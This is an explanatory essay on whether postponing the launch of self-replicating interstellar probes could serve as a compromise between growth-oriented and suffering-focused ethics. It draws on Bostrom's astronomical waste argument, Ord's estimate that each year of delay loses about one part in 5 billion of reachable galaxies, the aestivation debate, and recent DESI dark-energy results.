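# The cost of delaying cosmic expansion as a bargaining concession

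## The proposed bargain and the two sides to it

Cosmic expansion is the spread of a civilisation from its home star to other stars and, in time, to other galaxies. Some people think it would be the best thing humanity ever did, while others fear it would create suffering on a scale Earth has never known. One possible compromise is a delay. Suppose one side wants to launch self-replicating probes now. These are uncrewed craft that build copies of themselves, and possibly a settlement, from material at their destination. In the simplest version of the bargain, that side agrees to wait until there is good assurance that the beings created by the expansion will fare well, and in exchange the other side stops opposing the launch.

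Nobody can build such probes yet, so "now" means the earliest date at which somebody could. Space is expanding and distant galaxies are receding from ours, so each year of waiting puts a few more of them permanently out of reach.

### Growth-oriented and suffering-focused values

People hold growth-oriented values if they think that a larger flourishing civilisation, spread over more of the universe, is a better one. The standard statement of the case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and a sufficiently advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives. Each year before that civilisation arrives, energy that could have supported such lives is lost.

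Bostrom reasons as a total utilitarian would, adding up everyone's well-being, but he points out that many others reach the same conclusion. Someone who values noble character, close relationships or beauty will also see the unused stars as an enormous loss, as long as she thinks that good things add up across people and doesn't discount them for coming later. He also assumes that the new lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people already believe it of lives today, but the other side is less ready to accept it.

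People with suffering-focused values give preventing suffering, especially intense suffering, priority over creating happiness or other goods. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most such views are pluralistic, meaning that they hold that other things matter morally too. Knutsson and Vinding write in a general introduction to these views that the main concern is usually severe suffering rather than mere discomfort.

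In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces, by spreading wild animals, simulated minds and software that can feel pain. He was counting only suffering, and he grants in a footnote that expansion would plausibly add happiness too, so a growth-oriented reader could accept his estimate and still favour expansion. The essay opens with two epigraphs that show how far apart the two sides are. The space enthusiast Marshall Savage writes that turning away from the stars would be "a crime of unutterable magnitude", while C.S. Lewis prays that humanity never leaves Earth "to spread its iniquity elsewhere".

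Both sides care about welfare, and they disagree little about people who already exist. Everyone agrees that relieving a patient's pain is good. They disagree about creating new populations. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, points out that colonising space is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called a different-people, different-number choice. It determines who will exist and how many of them there will be, so it doesn't help much to ask whether it improves any particular person's life. One has to decide whether a world with all the extra lives, both good and terrible, is better than a world without them.

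Gottlieb borrows a test from the researcher David Althaus. Suppose you could create a world in which x people live in a kind and peaceful utopia while 100 others suffer extremely. What is the smallest x at which you would do it? Now take a planned settlement with a million good lives for every hundred terrible ones (the figures are illustrative). Someone whose x is 10,000 would want it built, while someone whose x is a billion would want the place left barren. They may agree about every fact, including what each inhabitant would feel. Building more settlements wouldn't bring them closer, since a thousand would be a thousand times as good to the first person and a thousand times as bad to the second.

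A bargain is possible despite this disagreement because a condition on welfare can satisfy both people without either changing their x. The person whose x is a billion asks for ten million good lives per terrible one. If the builders can keep terrible lives below that rate, both people want the settlement.

The bargain doesn't work for everyone. Gottlieb distinguishes three versions of negative utilitarianism, the strictest kind of suffering-focused view. On the strong version, only suffering counts, so no amount of happiness can outweigh it. On the threshold version, there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh. On the weak version, which Gottlieb finds the most plausible of the three, suffering counts for more than happiness. Someone who holds the weak version can come to favour a well-run settlement, but someone who holds the strong version can at best be indifferent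 to one, unless it also relieves suffering elsewhere.

### What expansion would physically involve

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, give the fullest engineering sketch of cosmic expansion. They start from what known physics permits and assume that people will eventually copy whatever nature can do and automate whatever task anyone can perform. They distinguish the replicator, the part that copies itself, from the probe, which is the replicator plus the rockets and other equipment that carry it to its destination.

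The mass of the replicator is very uncertain. Their upper bound is 500 tons, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would have needed 500 years to make one copy. Their own model uses 30 grams, a figure inspired by the acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a large tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns.

A fixed launcher at home would accelerate the probe, so that it needn't carry fuel for its own departure. The probe would then coast, for millions of years if it is bound for another galaxy. It must carry the means to stop, which make up most of its weight. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that braking a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light with nuclear fission rockets would require a probe of about 35 tonnes. The replicator would land on an asteroid or planet, spread collectors to catch starlight, and mine the rock for material to build more machines. Those machines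 could build a settlement around that star, probes for the next stars, or both. Armstrong and Sandberg also estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output would power the launches needed to start colonising every galaxy within reach.

The astronomer David Kipping describes the spread of probes between galaxies with three numbers, as Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports: the rate at which galaxies without probes gain them, the speed at which the probes travel, and the date the first ones appear. A bargain about delay changes only the date, and does not by itself make the spread slower or gentler once it begins.

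The inhabitants need not make the trip, because machines at the far end could build or run whatever minds the senders chose, immediately or much later. Armstrong and Sandberg think a self-replicating ship carrying human couples and a factory would weigh thousands of tons and have many social problems. Data is far lighter, and they calculate that a gram of diamond could in principle store all the world's data at the time they wrote, along with the brain connections of everyone in Britain.

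### What "delay" can mean

That last possibility means the bargain could take two forms. The parties can postpone the launch, keeping every craft at home, or they can postpone only the populating. In the second case, the probes leave, land and take control of the material, but create no sentient beings until the agreed conditions hold. The growth-oriented side loses far less under this arrangement, because its probes set out before the galaxies move out of reach, and it gives up only some use of those places for a while.

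People have already defended similar proposals. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) mentions a civilisation that expands only digitally and uses the physical universe for resources. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that governments might prefer to bring resources back to the Solar System without settling humans or AIs outside it, because they could not hope to rule a colony many light years away.

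The deal is weaker for the suffering-focused side than it looks. Once the probes have gone, somebody has to rely on them to keep waiting. Tomasik also worries that the learning software inside advanced machines may itself suffer, so even an "empty" launch could carry suffering with it. However, a halt on launches would not prevent suffering at home, because a civilisation could run enormous numbers of simulated minds on the Sun's energy without launching anything.

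The length of the wait is a separate matter, and people use the one word for three quite different arrangements.

A fixed delay ends on a set date, so a growth-oriented person can work out in advance what she would lose. The other side gets time, but no promise that anyone will use it well. One Effective Altruism Forum post, *An informal review of space exploration*, describes humanity forgetting about space for 200 years and then setting out much more easily, with fusion, antimatter and replicating robots. Its reason for waiting is convenience, not concern about suffering.

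A conditional delay ends when civilisation passes an agreed test, called the release condition. JordanStone wants a ban on interstellar travel until humanity has worked out how to govern a galaxy. He mainly fears that a distant colony will destroy everyone else, though his requirements also cover astronomical suffering. The book *The Case Against The Stars* is closer to the bargain discussed here. It makes a precautionary argument for holding off on certain kinds of colonisation activity until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering.

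An indefinite ban has no end date and no test for lifting it. Lewis's prayer is such a ban. According to Gottlieb, several recent critics of colonisation hold that nobody should pursue it in the foreseeable future, which is in practice also an indefinite ban.

A release condition can become a ban if its terms are strict enough. JordanStone concedes that three of his own six requirements "basically describe God". Adding beings increases total suffering almost regardless of how good their lives are, so a test that forbids any increase forbids expansion. Gottlieb would limit the concern to futures in which lives on the whole go vastly worse than they otherwise would have, and civilisation could pass a test based on that idea. Growth-oriented people have good reason to read such wording closely. Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, fears that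 sceptics will get human flourishing in space "delayed or prevented", and a badly drafted condition would turn delay into prevention.

### How the idea arose

The parts of the bargain appeared over about eighteen years.

- 2003: Bostrom argues that each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, and that safety nonetheless matters far more than speed.
- 2011: Tomasik proposes that people who want to reduce suffering let others spread into space in return for stronger safeguards.
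- 2013: Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, adds that rival factions will find it easiest to settle terms before the first probes leave.
- 2021: Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the affectable universe, meaning everything a light signal sent from here now could ever reach, shrinks by about one part in five billion a year.

Tomasik asked for safeguards rather than years of delay. The delay bargain combines his offer with Ord's figure. If a year of delay loses the other side so small a share of what it wants, then asking for several years seems like a small request.

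It isn't obvious that Tomasik would have wanted a delay. Some people argue that humanity should stay around and learn more, because it can always decide later whether to spread. He replied that future humans would probably do the wrong thing much of the time. He still called waiting and learning "plausibly Kaldor-Hicks efficient", which means that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, but the losers he had in mind were the suffering reducers. He was not comparing an early launch with a late one, so this doesn't rule out the bargain, but it is a reason not to assume that more time always benefits suffering reducers.

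Whether the bargain is a good one therefore depends on more than Ord's fraction. It also depends on which growth-oriented people would regard that loss as small and which would be appalled by it. Civilisation might destroy itself during the wait, or it might emerge with faster ships and better plans. It also matters whether waiting would improve the lives of the new populations or only postpone the same harm, and how much anyone could put right after the first probes had gone. Finally, the bargain depends on what would hold the growth-oriented side to its promise if that side also controlled the rockets.

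## How much of the universe a year of delay loses

Ord estimates that each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, which makes delay sound minor. Bostrom's estimate of ten trillion possible lives lost each second makes it sound ruinous. The two figures are compatible because they measure different losses. Which loss matters more depends on what a future civilisation could do with a star.

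### Where one part in 5 billion comes from

Cosmologists track the expansion of space with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, the expansion speeds up because of dark energy, an unexplained property of empty space whose density never changes. In the long run, a(t) doubles about every 12 billion years. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its 54 companions in the Local Group together, but the expansion carries everything else away.

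Ord uses comoving distance, which is distance on a map of space as it is today, to keep the expansion of space out of the arithmetic. A galaxy now 10 billion light years away stays at roughly the same position on the map however far it recedes. Light always crosses one light year of actual space per year, but as space expands, that light year covers less of the map. A beam of light covers one light year of the map this year, but will cover only half a light year per year once space has doubled in size, and a quarter once it has quadrupled.

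Add up all those shrinking steps and you get the farthest the beam can ever go:

R = c × ∫ dt / a(t), taken from now to the end of time

where c is the speed of light. Because the stretching becomes exponential, the sum is finite, in the same way that 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never gets past 2. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026), which tests an alternative theory of dark energy, uses the same integral to define what cosmologists call the future event horizon. Such a horizon exists only in an accelerating universe, a condition that matters later.

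There is no simple formula for a(t), so Ord calculates it row by row in a spreadsheet, for a universe that is about 69 per cent dark energy and 31 per cent matter. He finds that a light beam released at the Big Bang could cover 62.9 billion light years of map in all, of which it would have covered 46.4 billion by now. The remaining 16.5 billion light years is the radius of the affectable universe.

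If the beam leaves a year later, it misses this year's step of one light year, so the radius falls by one light year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so a tiny percentage fall in the radius causes a percentage fall about three times as large in the volume. The yearly loss is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord gives as about one in 5 billion. He estimates that the affectable universe contains 17.5 billion galaxies and rounds this up to 20 billion because the count is so uncertain. Either way, an average of about three galaxies a year drop out of reach, though whole clusters drop out together.

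The galaxies lost to a delay still exist, but nobody who leaves here after the delay can ever reach them. They are also the last galaxies anyone would have reached. On Ord's values, a beam of light sent today would take more than 400 billion years to reach the galaxies lost to a one-year delay.

Ord gives these losses for longer delays:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
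| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

In the first few rows, ten times the delay means ten times the loss. For longer delays, the loss grows more slowly. At the present rate, every galaxy would be out of reach in 5.5 billion years, but a fifth of them will actually still be reachable after ten billion. The loss slows because the annual step gets shorter as space stretches and because the reachable sphere has less surface as it shrinks. By 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group remain within reach.

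Any delay that two parties on Earth might plausibly agree on would be far shorter than the shortest in the table. Waiting a century would lose about one part in 55 million of everything that could be gained by launching now, or some 300 galaxies. Waiting ten thousand years, longer than all of recorded history, would lose about one part in 550,000, or some 30,000 galaxies. The number of galaxies is the absolute loss, and the fraction is the proportional loss.

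### Slower probes lose the same share

Real probes would travel more slowly than light, so the reachable universe, meaning the part that probes of a given top speed could reach if launched now, is smaller than the affectable universe, often much smaller. The proportion of the reachable universe lost to a late start is hardly greater for slow probes than for fast ones.

A probe that maintains half the speed of light covers half the distance light does, so it can reach a radius of 8.25 billion light years instead of 16.5 billion. Leaving a year late reduces that radius by half a light year instead of a whole one, so the fraction lost is the same. This is true at any speed the probe maintains, because the speed cancels out.

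The absolute numbers depend heavily on travel speed, because the reachable volume is proportional to the cube of the speed. At half the speed of light, about 2.5 billion galaxies are within reach, and a year's delay loses about a third or half of one. At a tenth of light speed, about 20 million are within reach, and one is lost for about every 300 years of delay. At 2 per cent, only about 160,000 are within reach, and it would take a delay of about 40,000 years to lose one.

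Ord stops at 2 per cent because his argument relies on galaxies being spread evenly through space. That is roughly true over distances of 300 million light years or more, which is about as far as a probe at 2 per cent of light speed could ever get. Below that speed, the answer depends on which galaxies are nearby. At about 0.2 per cent of light speed, a probe can barely escape the Milky Way, and the calculation hardly applies. Slower probes also have less time to leave, since at 2 per cent of light speed the Local Group is cut off from everything else in about 80 billion years rather than 150 billion.

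A craft that coasts through expanding space gradually slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. To hold a constant speed, it must keep firing its engines, or stop along the way and set off again. The probes that Armstrong and Sandberg described coast the whole way, which roughly halves their range. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković 2017), which builds on that earlier work, puts the range at half light speed at 1.24 billion parsecs, or about 4 billion light years, compared with 8.25 billion light years at a constant speed. But a probe launched a year later slows down in the same way, so coasting has little effect on the proportional loss from a year's delay, although it cuts the number of galaxies at stake to about an eighth. For a slow probe that coasts all the way, Ord's cosmological values imply a yearly loss of about one part in 6 billion (he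 doesn't give this figure himself).

### Bostrom's ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom bases his count on what the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, could support now if anyone were there to use them. The count does not depend on galaxies moving out of reach.

He estimates that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ human minds at once and the whole supercluster could run 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives every second. The calculation assumes that simulating a convincing world for these minds wouldn't take much more computing power than simulating the minds themselves.

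Bostrom also makes an estimate for biological humans, since many readers will doubt that a person could live in a computer. If an average star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. He also mentions a much higher estimate by Ćirković, at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century, based on how fast entropy is increasing in the supercluster. He doesn't rely on it because it assumes that people could use all the lost order, which no known technology comes close to doing.

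These are estimates of how fast energy is being wasted. By Bostrom's count, a year's delay loses about 10³⁶ lives in the Virgo Supercluster, but by Ord's it loses nothing there, because none of the supercluster's stars moves out of reach. The three galaxies that Ord counts as lost each year are billions of light years outside the region that Bostrom considers.

The two kinds of loss are connected, though. A probe that leaves a year late arrives more than a year late, because space stretches the gap between the early probe and the late one while both are travelling. The extra delay is negligible within our own supercluster, but at the median distance of reachable galaxies, a one-year delay at launch grows to about five years by arrival. Closer to the edge of the reachable region it grows to decades and then millennia, and at the edge itself it becomes infinite. Ord counts the galaxies that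 the late probe never reaches. Bostrom is concerned with the loss in the galaxies it does reach, where the stars have burned unused for longer by the time it arrives.

### When burnt starlight matters

The starlight lost during a delay matters if settlers can use only starlight. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so a year's delay loses only one part in 10 billion of its lifetime output, about half of Ord's fraction. Bright, heavy stars burn out much faster and lose a larger share, while the smallest red dwarfs will shine for trillions of years and lose almost nothing. New stars will also keep forming for at least another trillion years. Light-speed probes would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion, so Ord expects them to find stars still burning almost everywhere.

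Bostrom's own remarks imply that a year of delay loses only a small share of the total. He says that cutting existential risk (the risk that civilisation is destroyed or its potential permanently and drastically curtailed) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is true only if each year of delay loses less than one part in a billion of the total. The figure of 10²⁹ lives a second expresses the same loss in absolute terms.

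But starlight may be the wrong thing to count, because stars turn very little of their matter into energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star radiates about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its life, and Ord puts the figure at under 0.1 per cent. The rest is still there when the star dies. Dropping matter into a black hole through the disc of hot gas around it turns 5.7 per cent of the mass into light, about eighty times as much. Nobody knows how to build a power station around a black hole. If future engineers can, or if they find something better, the light that escaped before they arrived is insignificant compared with the energy they could still extract.

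A Sun-like star left to burn for a year loses about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its usable material. If mass is what counts, the yearly loss of galaxies matters far more, because the fraction of reachable galaxies lost each year, by Ord's estimate, is a few thousand times larger. For a civilisation that can only catch starlight, the comparison is nearly reversed. It gives up little by losing the galaxies at the edge, because it would have reached them more than 400 billion years from now, when every star like today's Sun has long since died and mostly dim red dwarfs remain. Its main loss is the light escaping from nearer galaxies.

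Delay loses matter as well as starlight. According to Sandberg and colleagues, about 2.5 per cent of the matter that goes into new stars currently ends up in black holes. Its energy may still be recoverable, but nobody could build anything out of it. Winds also blow gas out of galaxies, and collisions throw stars and gas into intergalactic space. These losses are hard to estimate, and some reverse when gas falls back in. All of them are slow compared with any delay people are likely to negotiate.

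### Would it be better to use the energy later anyway?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that mainly wants to compute would gain enormously by waiting to use the resources it has claimed. To explain why we see no aliens, they suggest that the aliens claimed their territory long ago and are now aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer that runs its steps reversibly can avoid most erasures, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. Every civilisation therefore needs some energy to compute, and it needs less when its surroundings are colder.

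The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as space stretches. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees, set by the accelerating expansion. A unit of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues point out that using the Earth's mass for energy then would power more computation than using the whole observable universe now.

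They don't expect anyone to achieve the full factor, because at such temperatures the heat from a single erasure would take about 100 quadrillion years to dissipate. In a version they call more realistic, the computers run at a hundred-millionth of a degree, which the background will reach in about 270 billion years. That would still multiply the amount of computation by several hundred million. Ord adds that we may never build hardware that works reliably in such cold, and treats the calculation as an upper bound.

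If the argument is right, it largely answers Bostrom's complaint for anyone who is time-neutral, which means giving a good the same weight whenever it occurs. Running minds on today's starlight would be a terrible use of energy, so it hardly matters that nobody is doing it. But Ord's loss from arriving late remains, because sleeping aliens have to claim their galaxies before they go to sleep or the expansion will carry them away. A growth-oriented person who accepted the argument would still want the probes to leave on time, but she would want them to wait before creating anyone even without a bargain.

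Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the thermodynamics is wrong. In their view, erasing bits uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder, rather than energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature or date. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the disorder from each erasure must go into the background radiation, which takes more energy when the background is warm, but the universe has many other places to put it.

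The simplest example is a pair of objects, one hot and one cold. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasing machine and move the unwanted disorder into the colder object until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits the machine can erase depends only on how far the pair was from equilibrium at the start. The engine exchanges no heat with the background radiation, so neither the background's temperature nor the length of the wait affects that number.

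Bennett and colleagues find one situation in which a civilisation gains by waiting. It would have to control all the matter it could ever get and have used that matter up, so that everything was at one uniform temperature. The only thing left to exploit would then be the temperature difference between its warm matter and the cooling sky. Exploiting that difference bit by bit as the sky cooled would waste nearly all of it, so the civilisation should wait and do everything at the end. It could put off the need to wait for a long time by building an insulated box around some empty space, trapping the background radiation inside, and using the box as a fresh cold object.

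The reply looks right about the main point. Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned that something other than energy could be used instead, but supposed that a store of it would probably take work to make unless one could be found untapped. Stars and planets in a cold sky are such a store. However, Bennett and colleagues use a simplified model without real cosmic expansion, and they say a more realistic one might undermine both sides. Still, a growth-oriented negotiator shouldn't count on a bonus of 10³⁰ to make up for lost galaxies.

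If one bit of negentropy allows one erasure at any date, a time-neutral person gains nothing by using it late, but she loses nothing either. That holds only for material that somebody is looking after. An unattended star destroys negentropy as it burns, and a machine that has taken control of the material can in principle stop or limit the waste. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has every reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even if it is cold and inert. So whichever side of the dispute is right, a time-neutral person loses little by postponing only the populating, provided that the probes are there to guard the material.

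### If the standard model is wrong

All of Ord's numbers depend on ΛCDM, which he acknowledges is not settled. He sorts the alternatives by dark energy's w, its pressure divided by its energy density. Ordinary matter has a w of 0, and dark energy in ΛCDM has a w of exactly −1.

If w is between −1 and −⅓, the expansion still accelerates but never becomes exponential, and only a finite number of galaxies are within reach. If w is below −1, the universe ends in a Big Rip, in which the expansion tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and the distance between any two particles becomes infinite at a definite time. If w is above −⅓, there is no limit to how many galaxies light can reach, whether it is sent today or next year.

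That last case would remove the yearly loss, but Ord warns against assuming that it would bring unlimited wealth. Matter may decay before anyone reaches most of it, leaving stray particles that would not be worth collecting. Other civilisations would probably appear on all sides, and each would end up with a finite share. Still, he leaves open the possibility that a civilisation with unlimited room could follow a scheme by the physicist Freeman Dyson for doing an infinite amount of thinking with a finite supply of energy.

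The estimate that a year of delay loses one part in 5 billion changes little across the measured range of w, provided w stays constant. The yearly loss is 3 divided by R, the distance in light years that light can still cover, so a larger R means a smaller loss. Ord says that measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1. Varying w by that much in either direction, with his other values unchanged, gives an R of about 14 to 19 billion light years and a yearly loss between one part in 4.8 billion and one part in 6.5 billion. Even in the Big Rip case, at a w of −1.1, the tearing would not begin for about 100 billion years.

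A w that changes over time would be different, and since 2024 there has been some evidence that it does change. The evidence comes mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is on a telescope in Arizona and maps the distances of millions of galaxies. As Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) explains, sound waves in the early universe made pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be about 490 million light years apart than chance would predict. Astronomers use that distance as a ruler. By measuring how long it appears at different distances from us, and so at different times in the past, they can work out how fast space was expanding.

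In March 2025 the DESI team reported that dark energy seemed to be weakening. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news article, DESI's data alone disagree with ΛCDM at only 2.3σ, where σ measures how unlikely the disagreement would be by chance. Adding data on the Big Bang's leftover radiation raises this to 3.1σ. Adding supernovae as well gives between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue. Physicists normally want 5σ before announcing a discovery.

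If the result is real, dark energy changes over time, which the DESI team describes with the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where w₀ is today's value and wₐ governs how quickly it changes. Cahill (2025), in *A DESI universe with time-dependent dark energy is 119 Myr younger*, takes one of the team's fits, with w₀ at −0.752 and wₐ at −0.86, and gives the density of dark energy as a function of the size of space. Extended into the future, his expression has dark energy falling to 27 per cent of its present density when cosmic distances have doubled, and to about 4 per cent when they have tripled. Before they have quadrupled, there is more matter than dark energy, and gravity is slowing the expansion. In such a universe light can eventually reach any galaxy, so R is infinite and a year of delay puts no galaxy permanently out of reach.

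The formula is too weak a basis for this conclusion, which would strengthen the case for a delay. Astronomers chose the formula because it is a convenient fit to the past. Extended far enough into the future, it gives a w that climbs without limit, which makes it a poor forecast. Dark energy might weaken for a while and then level off, in which case R would be larger than 16.5 billion light years but still finite. If R doubled, the yearly loss would halve.

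In other extrapolations, expansion may stop or reverse. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted a model in which a slowly changing field produces dark energy. In 93.8 per cent of cases the fit favoured a future in which dark energy turns negative, and the universe may then collapse. *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025) instead predicts a "Big Stall", in which expansion suddenly halts in the distant future. A collapse would leave a limited amount of time, so each year of delay would use some of it up, however many galaxies remained within reach.

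Cosmologists disagree sharply about whether there is an acceleration to extrapolate. Wang and Mota (2025), in *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?*, say that the claim of dynamical dark energy is not robust. But they also find that no single dataset can clearly detect acceleration once w is free to vary, and they think that matter will probably dominate in the end. *Revisiting cosmic acceleration with DESI BAO* (2025) mentions an analysis in which the acceleration could already be over. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) calls the evidence for acceleration "iron-clad" so long as matter is spread more or less evenly through the universe. People who deny the acceleration have to suppose either that we live at the centre of a huge and oddly shaped region, or that small-scale lumpiness in matter makes the expansion only appear to accelerate. Nobody has explained how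 the lumpiness could have so large an effect.

The results from 2026 point in both directions. Space Daily reported that a more precise DESI measurement, released in July, moved part of the evidence back towards the standard model. In September, Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars had moved it away again. *Cosmological inference from a joint DESI DR1 full-shape power spectrum and bispectrum* (2026) studies in more detail how galaxies cluster and gets a w₀ of −0.74 and a wₐ of −1.40, which are far from the values for a constant dark energy. But it uses only the first year of DESI data, and its uncertainties are so wide that a constant dark energy fits as well.

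In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) interviewed two cosmologists who draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. George Efstathiou of Cambridge notes that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but says he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. According to Centrum.cz, the full analysis of five years of data, covering some 47 million galaxies and quasars, is expected in 2027.

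One part in 5 billion per year of delay is a reasonable working figure for now, though the true loss may well be smaller. In most of the DESI fits that depart from ΛCDM, dark energy weakens over time, which would keep more galaxies within reach for longer. The exception is a universe that eventually collapses, where the time left before the collapse would matter more than the distance to the edge of the reachable region.

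## Which growth-oriented values find delay cheap

Such a small yearly loss makes delay look cheap. It may well be, but that doesn't follow from the cosmology alone. The full argument goes something like this:

1. A year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the resources that expansion could have used.
2. The value of expansion is roughly proportional to the resources used, so half as many galaxies would be about half as good.
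3. It doesn't matter when the good comes.
4. It doesn't matter who enjoys it.
5. So a year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the value of expansion.
6. A loss that small is cheap.

Some support for the claim about resources doesn't depend on measuring dark energy. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste, which draws on the researcher Paul Christiano, the cosmos is about 10 billion years old. So without looking at any evidence, one wouldn't expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential in a year. The observed rates are roughly that size.

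The claims about value are more doubtful. People have mostly debated them in discussions of extinction because, as the same entry notes, writers who speak of "astronomical waste" usually mean the loss from never expanding, or expanding badly, rather than expanding late. But the assumptions are much the same in both cases. Nick Beckstead, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the argument assuming that the importance of the future grows roughly in line with the number of people in it. He took an impartial view, left out duty, virtue and justice, and admitted that some of the other standard assumptions were debatable.

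Bostrom thinks his argument survives somewhat looser assumptions. The waste would still be enormous, he says, if only a significant part of what is good added up in this way, or if people gave somewhat less weight to the future. But his claim is about the absolute size of the waste. The claim that delay loses only a tiny share is much more fragile, because even very mild discounting overturns it.

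### Why three galaxies a year can decide nothing

An expected-value maximiser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose she thinks that successful expansion starting now would be worth V, and that the chance of success is p. Waiting would lose a fraction f of the value and change the chance of success to q. Launching now is worth pV to her, and waiting is worth q(1 − f)V. She should wait if

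q(1 − f) > p

V cancels because it multiplies both sides. If the universe had a thousand times as many reachable galaxies, she would lose three thousand of them with each year of delay instead of three, but she would make the same choice.

For a century's delay, the fraction lost, f, is about 0.000002 per cent. If opponents had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of stopping expansion altogether, and would drop their opposition in return for the delay, an advocate of expansion who agreed would gain, in expectation, about half a million times as much as she lost. She would lose some 300 galaxies, which is enormous by ordinary standards but too small a share of the total to change her decision.

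Ord makes this point when he says that "for most purposes it is the relative scale that matters". He adds that a year's delay would also be worth it if it improved what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. There may be a lot of room for such improvement. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a view on which only a narrow range of futures achieve most of what is possible, and many that look fantastically advanced fall far short. Anyone who holds that view will care much more about how people use the galaxies than about losing a few of them.

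Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* criticises Bostrom's view that impartial altruists should put existential risk before everything else, and argues that they should also try to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent this century. If Forethought is right, these improvements also matter more than the launch date, so its disagreement with Bostrom doesn't strengthen the case for expanding sooner.

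However, V drops out only when the benefit of waiting is also a share of the cosmic future. Suppose the other side offered something earthly in return for a century's delay, such as the money to end malaria. Then V would appear on one side only, and its size would matter enormously. The LessWrong essay *the astronomical sacrifice dilemma* shows that, on Bostrom's higher estimate of the lives at stake, a delay of a tenth of an attosecond (10⁻¹⁹ seconds) loses as many lives as there are people on Earth.

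For someone who really counted that way, no gift to the present population could make up for even one second of delay. She could still accept a century's delay in return for a slightly better chance of reaching the stars. Delay is a small loss to her only when compared with other things that affect the whole cosmic future, and she would accept it in exchange for almost nothing else.

### The case for counting the lives

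Suppose waiting brings no benefit, so the probes are no safer, the settlements are no better and the opponents are no friendlier. Then q equals p, and waiting is worse because it leads to the same future without some of the good lives.

The fact that the missing lives are a tiny share of the total does not justify losing them. One part in 5 billion of the people now alive is one or two people. If a government carelessly killed two people, nobody would accept the excuse that they were a tiny fraction of humanity, because the size of the world population has no bearing on how bad their deaths are. A growth-oriented person can say the same about the lives that three lost galaxies would have held.

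At the low end of Ord's estimate, an average galaxy has about 50 billion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, as Bostrom cautiously assumed for nearer stars, three galaxies could hold nearly 200 billion times the present population at any one time. This figure is very rough, since most of the stars will be dim red dwarfs by the time anyone could get there, but even a thousandth of it would be nearly 200 million times the present population.

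The comparison with killing is imperfect, because the two people exist and want to go on living, while the inhabitants of the lost galaxies never come into existence and so can't be wronged. But a total utilitarian doesn't think this difference makes the loss any smaller.

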